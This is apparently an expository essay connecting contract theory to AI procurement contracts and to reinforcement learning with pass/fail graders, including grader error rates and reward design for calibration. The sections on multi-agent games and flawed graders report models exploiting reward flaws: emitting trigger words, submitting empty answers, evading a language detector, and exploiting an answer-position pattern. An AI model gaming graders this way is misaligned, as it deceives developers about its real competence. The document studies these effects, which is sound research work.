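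This result depends on the threat of pauses. If an agent who stopped could never start again, the firm could stay silent throughout, raise the reward over time and keep the whole surplus. The result also depends on there being only one success. If the agent can succeed repeatedly and the firm sees each success for free, it should tell him at once and pay c/λ each time. Ely and colleagues find that silent phases become useful again if observing successes is expensive enough. Competition can also change the best design. In the optimal contest in Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues' *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, contestants are always told about their own successes. The contest runs in cycles of fixed length, and a new cycle starts if nobody has succeeded.

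The performance measure still has only two values, but pay in the two-phase scheme has three levels because an early success earns more than a late one. The evidence for such schemes is mostly anecdotal. Ely and colleagues cite David Maister's observation that partners in professional firms often withhold performance information from associates to prolong their trial period. They suggest testing whether promotions cluster at the end of a silent phase and whether earlier promotions bring larger rewards.

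### Whether to review midway

Many employers evaluate performance before a project or trial period ends. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds that whether this helps depends on how much the principal can pay. In the model, a risk-neutral agent works or shirks, output is noisy, and payments must lie between zero and a maximum M. Neither side sees output until the end unless the principal schedules a review. Past output does not affect how productive later work is, so a review can help only through its effect on the agent's incentives.

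Without a review, the best contract is again an all-or-nothing payment of M at a single pass mark. In the paper's example, the project lasts 1.5 units of time, and each unit of work produces 1 and costs the agent 0.6. If M is 5, a mark that 20% of working agents reach leaves them a surplus of only about 0.1, and a review at any date would lower the principal's payoff. If M is 2, the mark must be low enough for 65% to reach, which gives the agent a surplus of 0.4 and the principal a payoff of 0.195. A review at time 1.09 raises the principal's payoff to 0.239.

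The best review sorts agents into four groups. With M equal to 2, their outcomes are roughly as follows.

| Output at the review | Share of working agents | Consequence | Agent's expected gain from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.41 | 26% | Leaves without pay | 0 |
| 0.41 to 1.16 | 27% | Continues, with a hard final test | 0.12 |
| 1.16 to 1.62 | 17% | Continues, with an easy final test | 1.63 |
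| Above 1.62 | 31% | Gets 2 at once and stops working | 2 |

Under the hard test, 19% of agents who work in the second phase pass, compared with 6% of those who shirk. Under the easy test, 94% and 81% pass. Both tests therefore give the agent the same incentive to work in the second phase, but the easy one is worth far more to him. The principal can use an easy final test to reward good work in the first phase without reducing his effort in the second. For the best results, even this reward is too small, so she pays the maximum and also releases the agent from further work.

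Cetemen and colleagues call these future rewards "incentive capital", and a late review leaves little of it to hand out. An early review leaves more, but output barely reflects effort by then. In their model, reviews very close to the start are never the best choice. If the maximum payment is large enough, the principal should hold no review. If it is slightly too small for a final test alone to motivate work throughout the project (below 1.96 in the example), adding a review can provide enough motivation.

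The four groups remain if the agent can work for only part of a phase. However, the principal has to make the easy test harder, because the agent could otherwise pass it without working for the whole phase. If the review date stays the same, the share of working agents who pass this test would fall from 94% to 89%. The hard test does not change.

Much of the static theory carries over to this model. Each final test still has a single pass mark, and every agent receives either nothing or the maximum. But the same final output can earn the maximum for one agent and nothing for another, depending on the review.

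### Evidence from sales quotas

Salespeople know how close they are to their quota and can often hurry or delay orders in response. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for signs of this in the sales of manufacturing firms. Because firms' fiscal years end at different times, he could separate the influence of annual pay schemes from ordinary seasonal demand. Compared with the middle of the fiscal year, sales were higher at the end and lower at the beginning. This fits with agents rushing to meet annual targets, but company totals can't show how much of the rise came from extra work and how much from changes in the timing of orders.

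Data on individual deals can separate the two better. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a software vendor whose commission rate rose with a salesperson's sales in the quarter. Salespeople timed their deals to benefit from the higher rates and gave customers larger discounts in quarters when closing a deal paid them more. He estimated that the mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of revenue. Barron and colleagues show that shifting output between periods is equivalent to gambling in their model, so a linear commission would remove the incentive to time deals.

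Steenburgh (2008), in *Effort or Timing*, was more favourable about lump-sum bonuses, finding that they mainly made salespeople work harder instead of shifting orders. A rising commission rate tempts salespeople to move extra deals into a good quarter because each further deal earns more, while a lump-sum bonus gives them no reason to bring forward more orders than they need to meet the quota.

*A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics* (Misra and Nair, 2011) uses three years of data on 87 salespeople at a contact lens manufacturer to estimate how quotas and a ceiling on commissions affected effort. Based on the paper's recommendations, the firm adopted a new plan without quotas or a ceiling, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, although comparing sales before and after the change can't rule out other causes.

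*Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* (2014), by Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir, reports better results for quotas. It estimates a model of how salespeople respond to a plan with several kinds of bonus, and finds that bonuses raised productivity in all groups. Quarterly bonuses helped weaker performers keep pace with their annual quota, and extra commission above the quota kept the best performers working after they had reached it.

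## Does training an AI model resemble paying an agent?

When an AI system does the work, the agent could be the system itself or the company that runs it. The company has costs, wants money and can turn down a contract, so the theory applies to it directly. For a language model in training, most of the theory's premises are false or hold only because the developer builds them in. Even so, the formula for training looks almost the same as the incentive constraint.

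### Buying work from an AI provider

Providers of language models usually charge per token, which is a word or part of a word. The customer sees the text but not which model wrote it. Even the best model sometimes gives a poor answer, so a poor answer doesn't prove that the provider saved money by using a cheaper one. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying for measured quality instead of per token.

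Their contracts work even if the customer knows only the most that the provider could save, b. Suppose a test passes a share β of the best model's answers and a share α of a cheaper model's. (With several cheaper models, α belongs to the one that passes most often.) A contract based on this test needs

a maximum payment of b/(β − α) and an expected payment of b/(1 − α/β).

The customer should choose the test that minimises whichever amount she cares about. For example, the earlier strict and lenient tests require the same maximum payment, so a customer who worries only about her largest possible bill can use either. One who wants a low average bill should use the strict test.

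Saig and her co-authors' calculations for real models use Llama 2 and Code Llama, each in three sizes, with the largest as the model the customer wants. Contracts for an easy set of programming problems turned out more expensive than contracts for a harder set, because the three sizes had more similar pass rates on the easy problems. For conversation, another model, GPT-4, scored each answer from 1 to 10. The contract with the lowest average cost paid only for the best answers, at $4.82 per million tokens on average and up to $12.20. The contract with the lowest maximum payment had three levels: nothing for the worst score, a base rate for most answers and a little extra for the best. It cost $5.48 on average and at most $6.63. The paper notes that the first contract may put off a provider who dislikes risk. (The dollar figures are rough estimates based on electricity prices.)

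An earlier paper, *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023), considers a client who pays a firm to train a classifier, such as one that helps a hospital decide which patients to admit. The firm's hidden effort is the number of training examples it buys, and the client tests the classifier on examples the firm hasn't seen. A single pass mark minimised the maximum payment in more than 85% of the cases the paper examined, and simple contracts usually cost less than 1% more than the best contract. Setting the mark was riskier, and overestimating how much extra data would improve accuracy hurt the client far more than underestimating it. After even a slight overestimate, she set a mark that wasn't worth the firm's effort, and the firm bought as little data as possible.

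Checking quality can also be expensive. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the customer sees a coarse signal first and pays for a detailed evaluation only after certain results, much as the earlier principal bought a second test only after a fail. In experiments with question answering and programming, these contracts did better than contracts that cannot adapt.

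### Choosing a model and a token budget

A provider can cut corners by limiting the number of tokens as well as by using a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study both choices together. The customer sees only the accuracy of the answers and gives the provider a share s of their value. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens x, at a diminishing rate, towards a ceiling M:

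M(1 − e^(−kx)).

If each token costs the provider a, the provider uses ln(s/τ)/k tokens when s exceeds τ = a/(Mk), and none otherwise. A model that reasons before answering also needs a fixed number of tokens before its accuracy starts to rise.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to two small Llama models on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and assumed that the larger model costs four times as much per token. The provider then switches to the larger model when its share reaches about 37%. According to the fitted curves, the switch raises accuracy from about 47% to 70% and reduces the number of tokens from roughly 700 to 600, so paying per token would reward the provider for using the less accurate model. The customer also benefits from paying for the switch, because she keeps value equivalent to about 45 points of accuracy, compared with 37 under the best contract for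 the smaller model.

In simulations, a learning algorithm playing the provider switched at a share of 41%, and most of its other switching points on MATH were within about 10–15% of the predictions. Results were similar on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many subjects. The simulations used real answers from language models but no real firms. The paper considers only linear shares, so it doesn't show whether a bonus for reaching a pass mark would be cheaper.

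### Do language agents respond to payoffs?

A contract can motivate a language model agent only if the agent's behaviour responds to the terms. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring this response instead of assuming that the agent always chooses whatever pays best.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, made such measurements in a text-based game for two agents. An agent can answer an easy question of its own, which earns 0.35, or pay a cost k to find out which of the other agent's options is unsafe. The second choice makes the team succeed, which is worth 1 in total, and the agent receives a share s of that. An agent that maximises its own reward should therefore investigate if

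s > 0.35 + k.

Malenfant fixed the other agent's behaviour and varied both the share and the cost, collecting 3,015 decisions from each model. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 respectively. Sol always investigated just above the boundary and never just below it.

Fable 5 investigated in 98% of the cases where this lowered its own reward, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its written explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent away from the unsafe option. But when both agents were language models and played the whole game, Fable investigated 56% of the time when investigating cost nothing and only 6% of the time when it cost 0.15. A principal who wants to use incentives would therefore have to test a model in the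 setting where it will work.

Rewarding the team's success did not always lead the models to investigate either. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the models' prompts so that the models earned more in the game. For one model, Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of investigations fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new prompts relied on the fact that the option with the highest listed value was always unsafe. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. The original prompts still led to success at least 89% of the time in both cases. In terms of the theory, success was no longer a signal of effort, because the agents could achieve it without investigating.

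### From payments to parameter updates

These experiments mostly test how existing models respond to payoffs, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself. A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are often billions of numbers. During training, the model produces several answers to a problem, and an automatic grader marks each one right or wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make rewarded answers more likely.

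Let π(y) be the probability of answer y and r(y) its reward. The expected reward is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all answers. To increase it, the algorithm needs its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this from a basic fact of calculus, ∇log π = ∇π/π. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

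Σ r(y)∇π(y) = E[r(y) · ∇log π(y)],

which is known as the policy gradient. The algorithm estimates it by averaging r · ∇log π over the answers it has sampled.

For an agent who can vary effort a continuously, the incentive condition has nearly the same left-hand side:

E[u(w(x)) · ∂log f(x,a)/∂a] = C′(a).

The derivative of log f is fₐ/f, the continuous version of the score from the earlier sections. In both formulas, a reward counts in proportion to how much a small change in behaviour alters the chance of earning it. Adding the same amount to every reward has no effect in either formula, because the scores average to zero. This is why a flat wage gives no incentive, and why a training algorithm can subtract the average reward from every answer's reward without changing the expected update.

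The formulas are used differently, however. The principal chooses an effort level, then looks for wages that make the left-hand side equal to the marginal cost of that effort. The training algorithm has no marginal cost to match, unless the developer adds one. It takes a step that increases the expected reward, then samples again. Doubling every wage usually makes the agent work harder, whereas doubling every reward makes the basic algorithm take steps twice as large in the same direction.

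Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, removes the effect of a bonus's size. It compares several answers to the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. A bonus of 100 then has the same effect as a bonus of 1. Much of contract theory concerns the size of a bonus, and the similarity between the formulas doesn't justify applying that part of the theory to training. Which parts do apply depends on the theory's premises.

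### What remains hidden in training

A developer can read every word of an answer and calculate the exact probability the model gave it, but she can't easily see whether the answer is good in ways that the grader doesn't check. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines separate measures of whether a model's reasoning is sound and whether its final answer is right. Only the final answer affects the reward, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number earns the full reward.

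The premise that something valuable is unobserved therefore holds, but in a weaker form. An employer may never find out how hard an employee tried, but a developer can usually learn more about an answer by paying for more checking. The paper's title also suggests a more optimistic view, that rewarding answers encourages sound reasoning too. The theory would predict this if sound reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer, since a right answer then has a positive score.

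### Whether effort costs the model anything

By default, a model loses no reward by putting in more effort. A long chain of reasoning uses more of the developer's computing power, but a grader that checks only correctness gives the same reward to a correct answer of 100 tokens and one of 10,000. Some developers reduce the reward for longer reasoning. *Think in Blocks* (2025) trains a model to divide its reasoning into blocks and subtracts a penalty for their number and length. The penalty matters little while accuracy is low and more once the model answers most problems correctly.

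Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, take a view closer to contract theory. Developers often penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's answers and the original model's, so that training does not distort the original model too much. If D is this divergence and κ is the weight on the penalty, training settles where

E[r(y) · ∇log π(y)] = κ∇D.

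This has the same form as the incentive condition, with the penalty in place of the cost of effort. But the developer chooses κ and knows exactly how much each change in behaviour is penalised, whereas a principal has to take the agent's costs as given. The penalty also measures distance from the original model, which may have little to do with difficulty. For example, a lazy answer incurs a large penalty if the original model rarely gave lazy answers.

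### Learning from rewards instead of anticipating them

A contract affects what an agent does before any payment is made, because the agent knows the payment rule and expects the principal to follow it. In basic reinforcement learning, the model doesn't need to know the reward rule. It produces an answer, and the algorithm then uses the reward to update the model. The developer can keep the rule secret or change it halfway through training. She doesn't need to commit to grading in advance, but if she skips the grading, the algorithm can't make the update.

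A reward that no attempt earns has no effect either. Davis and Recht point out that a model must already answer some problems correctly before training on its right answers can improve it. One of the contracts for costly observation paid 100 million once in 10 billion cases. The theoretical agent would work for this chance, but a training run would almost certainly end before any answer earned the reward.

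Wang and colleagues instead describe training as a game in which the developer moves first by choosing rewards and the model "best-responds". This reasonably describes where training would end if it ran to completion, since the trained model would then maximise the reward minus the penalty, and it does not require the model to foresee anything. Malenfant's results suggest the distinction could become less clear, because some models already adjust their behaviour to payoffs described in a prompt. If a model had information about the reward rule during training, its answers could reflect it before any update.

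### Free rewards and attitudes to risk

A principal limits bonuses because she has to pay them. In training, a reward is only a number, and a reward of 1 costs the developer no more than a reward of 0. The developer pays for producing and grading the answers. Ranking tests by their expected payment therefore makes sense for buying AI work but not for training, where a false positive reinforces a bad answer rather than wasting a bonus.

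Rewards in training cost no money, but they still need limits, because training can push a model to earn high rewards with answers that are bad in other respects. Wang and colleagues restrict rewards to between 0 and a maximum B, which also limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour. They find that the best reward again has two levels, B for answers whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 for the rest.

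Raising one answer's reward takes probability from all the other answers in proportion to their probabilities. This benefits the user if that answer is worth more than the average answer the model would give, so answers above this average should get the maximum reward and answers below it should get nothing. In the paper's example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. If the developer uses the user's values as rewards, the neutral answer's probability rises to 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3, and the same penalty, it rises to 69%. The result resembles the earlier all-or-nothing bonus with a maximum payment, but the limit here protects against distortion instead of a large wage bill.

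The premise of risk aversion also fails for the basic algorithm, which maximises average reward, so a certain 0.5 is worth the same as a 50% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of 0. Davis and Recht show that some other algorithms effectively maximise a function of the pass rate p on each problem. Training only on right answers approximately maximises log p, so going from 1% to 2% on one problem counts as much as going from 50% to 100% on another. GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of √p.

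The function log p is concave in the pass rate on a whole problem, not in the reward for a single attempt, so it does not represent risk aversion even though a risk-averse agent's utility has a similar shape. GRPO's function is also convex for pass rates above 50%. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate, and under all of them the optimum for a flexible enough model is to answer every problem correctly. The earlier argument that extra grades reduce the wage bill of a risk-averse agent therefore gives no reason to use them in training.

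### Whether the model can refuse

A provider that expects to lose money can decline a contract, and the pay-for-performance model of Saig and colleagues includes this option. An AI model can't decline to be trained. It can refuse a request during training, but the algorithm treats the refusal like any other answer. In safety training, the developer may even want the model to refuse. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for example, describes training in which refusing a harmful request can earn the full reward.

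Refusal could still matter in one way. If a model refused every request of a certain kind, it would never produce the answers that the developer wants to reinforce, so training on its own attempts would make no progress, as with a problem that is too hard for it. The developer could get round this by training the model on examples written by someone else, but an employer has no such option with someone who has turned down the job.

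### Why a high pass rate can stop learning

The difference between anticipating rewards and learning from them has a practical consequence for pass marks. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing from a group in which all of them get the same mark. If each of eight independent attempts passes with probability p, this happens with probability

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update is the average difference between the passing and failing answers' scores, multiplied by the standard deviation of the marks. That standard deviation is largest when half the answers pass, so an even split gives the strongest update for any given difference. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) also finds that the signal is strongest at a pass rate of 50%. The table shows the average multiplier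 for groups of eight answers.

| Pass rate | Groups in which all marks are the same | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.21 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.03 |

Problems that are too hard cause the same trouble as problems that are too easy. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a model whose pass rate had fallen to 2%, which by this formula left 85% of groups without a signal. Bay and Yearick calculate from measured pass rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal.

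*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety* may show the effect in practice. GRPO did not learn from a set of 30 prompts, so the training set was expanded to 1,000. With 30 prompts, the algorithm returned to each one about 80 times. Once all eight answers to a prompt earned the full reward, their rewards stopped affecting training, and only the penalty for moving away from the original model still applied. The paper did not measure how many groups of answers this affected, and it offers this as an explanation, not a finding.

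*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several ways to deal with uninformative groups. Developers can discard these groups and sample more, or try to predict which problems will produce them and skip those. Discarding requires more sampling as the model improves. At a pass rate of 90%, the algorithm needs to sample about 14 answers on average to get one useful group of eight, and at 99% it needs about 104. Adding artificial failures to a group of eight passing answers produces an update, and the weight on each real answer grows with the number of failures added. But *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) finds that a larger weight doesn't improve performance.

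Some loss of signal is unavoidable, because even an algorithm that doesn't compare groups has less to gain from a problem that the model nearly always solves. This loss is harmless if passing answers are as good as the developer wants, but not if the pass mark is lenient.

A lenient pass mark, such as 10 out of 20 tests, was nearly ideal for paying a risk-averse agent who could only work or shirk, because he knew in advance what shirking would lead to. Training, however, can use only the scores that attempts actually receive.

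Suppose each of a model's answers faces 20 independent checks, such as tests of a computer program, and the developer is considering pass marks of 10, 15 and 18. The next table shows the share of groups of eight answers in which all eight get the same mark.

| Checks needed to pass | Model passes each check 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 85% | 1.4% | 91% |
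| 18 | 99.8% | 75% | 4% |

With a pass mark of 10, the model learns quickly at first, but most groups provide no signal by the time it passes 70% of the checks. With a pass mark of 18, it hardly ever gets a reward at the start. A developer who wants to take the model from 50% to 90% with pass/fail rewards would do better to start with a low pass mark and raise it as the model improves.

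## Pass/fail tests as training signals

The simplest automatic graders are programs that check a model's final answer to a maths problem against a known solution, or run its code against unit tests, which check that the code gives the right output for particular inputs. The model gets a reward of 1 if its answer or code passes and 0 if it fails. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most open reasoning models rely on it, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors.

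The theory suggests judging a pass/fail test by whether it sorts outputs according to how well they indicate what the developer wants, whether two outcomes are enough, and whether the pass mark is in the right place.

### Every pass grows by the same factor

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, as in the last section. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y and π(y) the trained model's. If the model can change each probability separately, then at the optimum it gains nothing by moving a little probability from one answer to another. The quantity

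r(y) − κ · ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

must therefore be the same for every answer. Since passing answers have a reward of 1 and failing answers a reward of 0, training multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/κ).

Training raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose 4% of the starting model's answers are correct, and all of them pass the test. Another 1% are wrong but also pass, such as programs that handle only the inputs in the tests.

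| Factor e^(1/κ) | Correct and passes | Wrong but passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 27.6% | 6.9% | 65.5% |
| 100 | 67.2% | 16.8% | 16.0% |
| 1,000 | 78.5% | 19.6% | 1.9% |

Among answers that pass, the ratio of correct to wrong stays at 4 to 1 throughout training, so accuracy can approach 80% but never exceed it. This limit is easy to miss because the test's false positive rate is only about 1%, but wrong answers start out 24 times as common as correct ones.

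False negatives are less harmful here. If the test also rejected half of the correct answers because of their format, the ratio would start at 2 to 1 and the limit would fall to 67%. But if no wrong answers passed, the limit would be 100% no matter how many correct answers the test rejected.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the optimal model for GRPO with a pass/fail reward and this kind of penalty, and proves that its pass rate is higher than the starting model's. GRPO's rescaling of rewards makes the factor depend on the pass rate, but it is still the same for all passing answers to a problem. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof works for any pass/fail reward, so it also covers false passes.

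Without the penalty, the ratio can change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as a competition between different approaches to a problem. In this model, among approaches that earn the same reward, whichever starts out most common eventually takes over. If the 4% of correct answers came from five methods at 0.8% each, and the 1% of false passes all came from one trick, the trick would take over because it started out more common than any single correct method.

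### How often graders are wrong

Programs that check final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. For example, a simple checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. In another audit, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

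Unit tests err more often by accepting wrong programs than by rejecting correct ones, because they try only a limited number of inputs. When researchers expanded the tests for the HumanEval programming problems by a factor of 80, measured pass rates fell by up to 19–29%.

A developer can also use a language model to mark each answer as right or wrong. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, one such grader passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems passed no wrong answers but failed 10.4% of correct ones. Language models can also write the tests, but when they did so to repair faulty ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

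Error rates can also change as the model improves. In one study, a grader without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A developer who measures the ratio of correct to false passes before training may therefore underestimate the problem.

### Random errors

An error is random if it does not depend on anything in the answer except whether the answer is correct. The effect of random errors depends mainly on

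J = (share of correct answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass).

The same difference determined the size of the bonus in the first section. With the penalty, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(J/κ), so random errors weaken training but do not cap accuracy at a fixed level. If the false passes in the example were spread randomly over all wrong answers, J would be 0.99. Training that would multiply the odds by 1,000 with a perfect test would then produce an accuracy of 97.5%, compared with 78.5% when the same wrong answers always pass.

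Rad and colleagues tested the effect of J by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly changed the results of the unit tests, used no penalty and ran each setting five times. The model's accuracy before training was 12.8%.

| Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers that fail | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
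| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and collapsed when it was slightly negative. The theory predicts that without the penalty, every run with a positive J would eventually reach the same accuracy, but the experiment was too short to confirm this.

At the same J, false positives did more damage than false negatives. This may be because, under GRPO's formula, the average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is J divided by the standard deviation of the marks. That standard deviation is small when nearly every answer fails. At the starting accuracy, the advantage is therefore more than twice as large with only false negatives as with only false positives. The order reverses once most answers are correct, so longer training might have given a different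 result.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how the distribution of errors across attempts affects training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, so it was not simply pass/fail. When they reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen 20% of groups of attempts, accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the 89.0% achieved without errors, although the 95% confidence interval allowed for a loss of up to 2.9 points.

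Reversing every result in a group exactly reverses the group's update, so if this happens with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one. Reversing results for individual attempts was more harmful. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when whole groups were reversed, though the 86.4% comes from only two runs.

Some models tolerate less noise than others. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

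### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

If a grader always makes the same mistake on answers with a particular feature, the model can learn to produce that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding flaws to a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

One flawed grader passed any answer that contained the word "Certainly". Accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. A model that opened with "Certainly" usually still worked through the sum, whereas one that mentioned Python wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

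This fits the ratio argument. Once nearly every answer contains the trigger word, nearly every answer passes, and the grader no longer favours correct ones. Accuracy then depends on how often answers with that word were correct at the start. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern with many short trigger phrases. If a phrase was common at the start and associated with wrong answers, training collapsed. If it was associated with correct answers, accuracy improved but then stalled. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear before they did harm.

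Consistent false negatives mostly delayed learning. One grader rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then learned to do the sums.

These flaws were artificial, but real graders can fail in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used a language model as the grader. In 5 of 10 runs, training collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to submit empty answers. Other false passes seem harder to exploit. Another study used programming tests that were known to accept some wrong programs. Training rewards were 8.4 points higher than with better tests, but accuracy on new problems was almost the same, and the number of false passes did not grow over 800 training steps.

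### Checking some answers twice

A developer who cannot run an accurate grader on every answer can run one on some of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast rule-based checker with a small language model that reviews some of the answers the checker rejects. It also adjusts the training updates for the estimated rate of false negatives. According to Gupta and Joshi, this improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based checker alone.

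Reviewing rejected answers recovers correct ones but does not remove false passes. If false passes limit accuracy, the developer should review the answers that pass. In the 4-to-1 example, a second check that caught half of the false passes would raise the limit from 80% to 89%.

Egashira and colleagues instead alternated between the flawed grader and a correct one. Using the correct grader at one step in ten prevented most of the damage where accuracy would otherwise have stalled, but they needed it at every second step where accuracy would have collapsed. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct answers.

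### Marks for "I don't know"

A test that marks answers only as right or wrong gives a model no reason to admit that it doesn't know. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, and abstaining scores zero, so even a wild guess is better than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes this argument about benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that widely used benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench give no credit for expressing uncertainty. The same incentive applies in training if the reward follows the same rule.

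Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Answering is then better than abstaining if

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, which doesn't match the formula.) The paper suggests stating the threshold in the question, so that the model can adjust how cautiously it answers. Whatever the threshold is, a model then does best by answering only when its confidence is above it.

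This scheme gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Adding t/(1 − t) to each reward and then multiplying by 1 − t changes them to 1, t and 0 without affecting which choice is best.

A pass/fail test can create the same incentive by passing every right answer, failing every wrong one and passing abstentions at random with probability t. The model then passes with probability p if it answers and t if it abstains, so it should answer only if p > t. For a risk-neutral learner, the random pass can therefore replace a third grade. The principal in an earlier section could likewise pay the full bonus to a random fraction of the agents whose results fell exactly at the cut-off.

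A developer would still normally do better to give a reward of t for abstaining. The lottery adds noise to the updates by giving identical abstentions different marks, and she can give a fractional reward without difficulty.

The lottery has a slightly different effect under GRPO, which approximately maximises the arcsine of √p instead of the pass rate p. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a question, so its pass rate is either 0 or 1 if it answers. With t at 75%, GRPO's objective favours answering when the model's confidence is above about 67%, and with t at 90%, when it is above about 80%. To get a threshold of 75% or 90%, the developer would have to set t higher.

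### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A threshold only shows whether the model's confidence is high enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give both an answer and a numerical confidence q. The reward combines a mark for correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result. In its simplest form, it is

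1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

If the model is right with probability p and reports confidence q, its average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true confidence. The average reward is then p², which rises with accuracy, so the model cannot gain by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of zero.

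Damani and colleagues report that this reward improves both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often answers are right. Training on correctness alone often made calibration worse and led to more wrong answers in subjects outside the training problems. They also found that, after training, giving more weight to answers with higher stated confidence improved accuracy.

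In principle, pass/fail marks could reproduce even this reward. The developer would add 1 to the reward, halve the result and pass the answer with that probability. An answer given with 80% confidence would then pass 98% of the time if right and 18% if wrong. At 20% confidence, the pass rates would be 68% and 48%. These marks would have the correct averages but would be very noisy, so a numerical reward is more useful here than it was for abstentions.

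### Where the pass mark lies

Programming tests usually require a solution to pass every unit test. Passing them all gives the strongest evidence that the program works if the tests are sound, but a single faulty test can make the pass mark far too strict.

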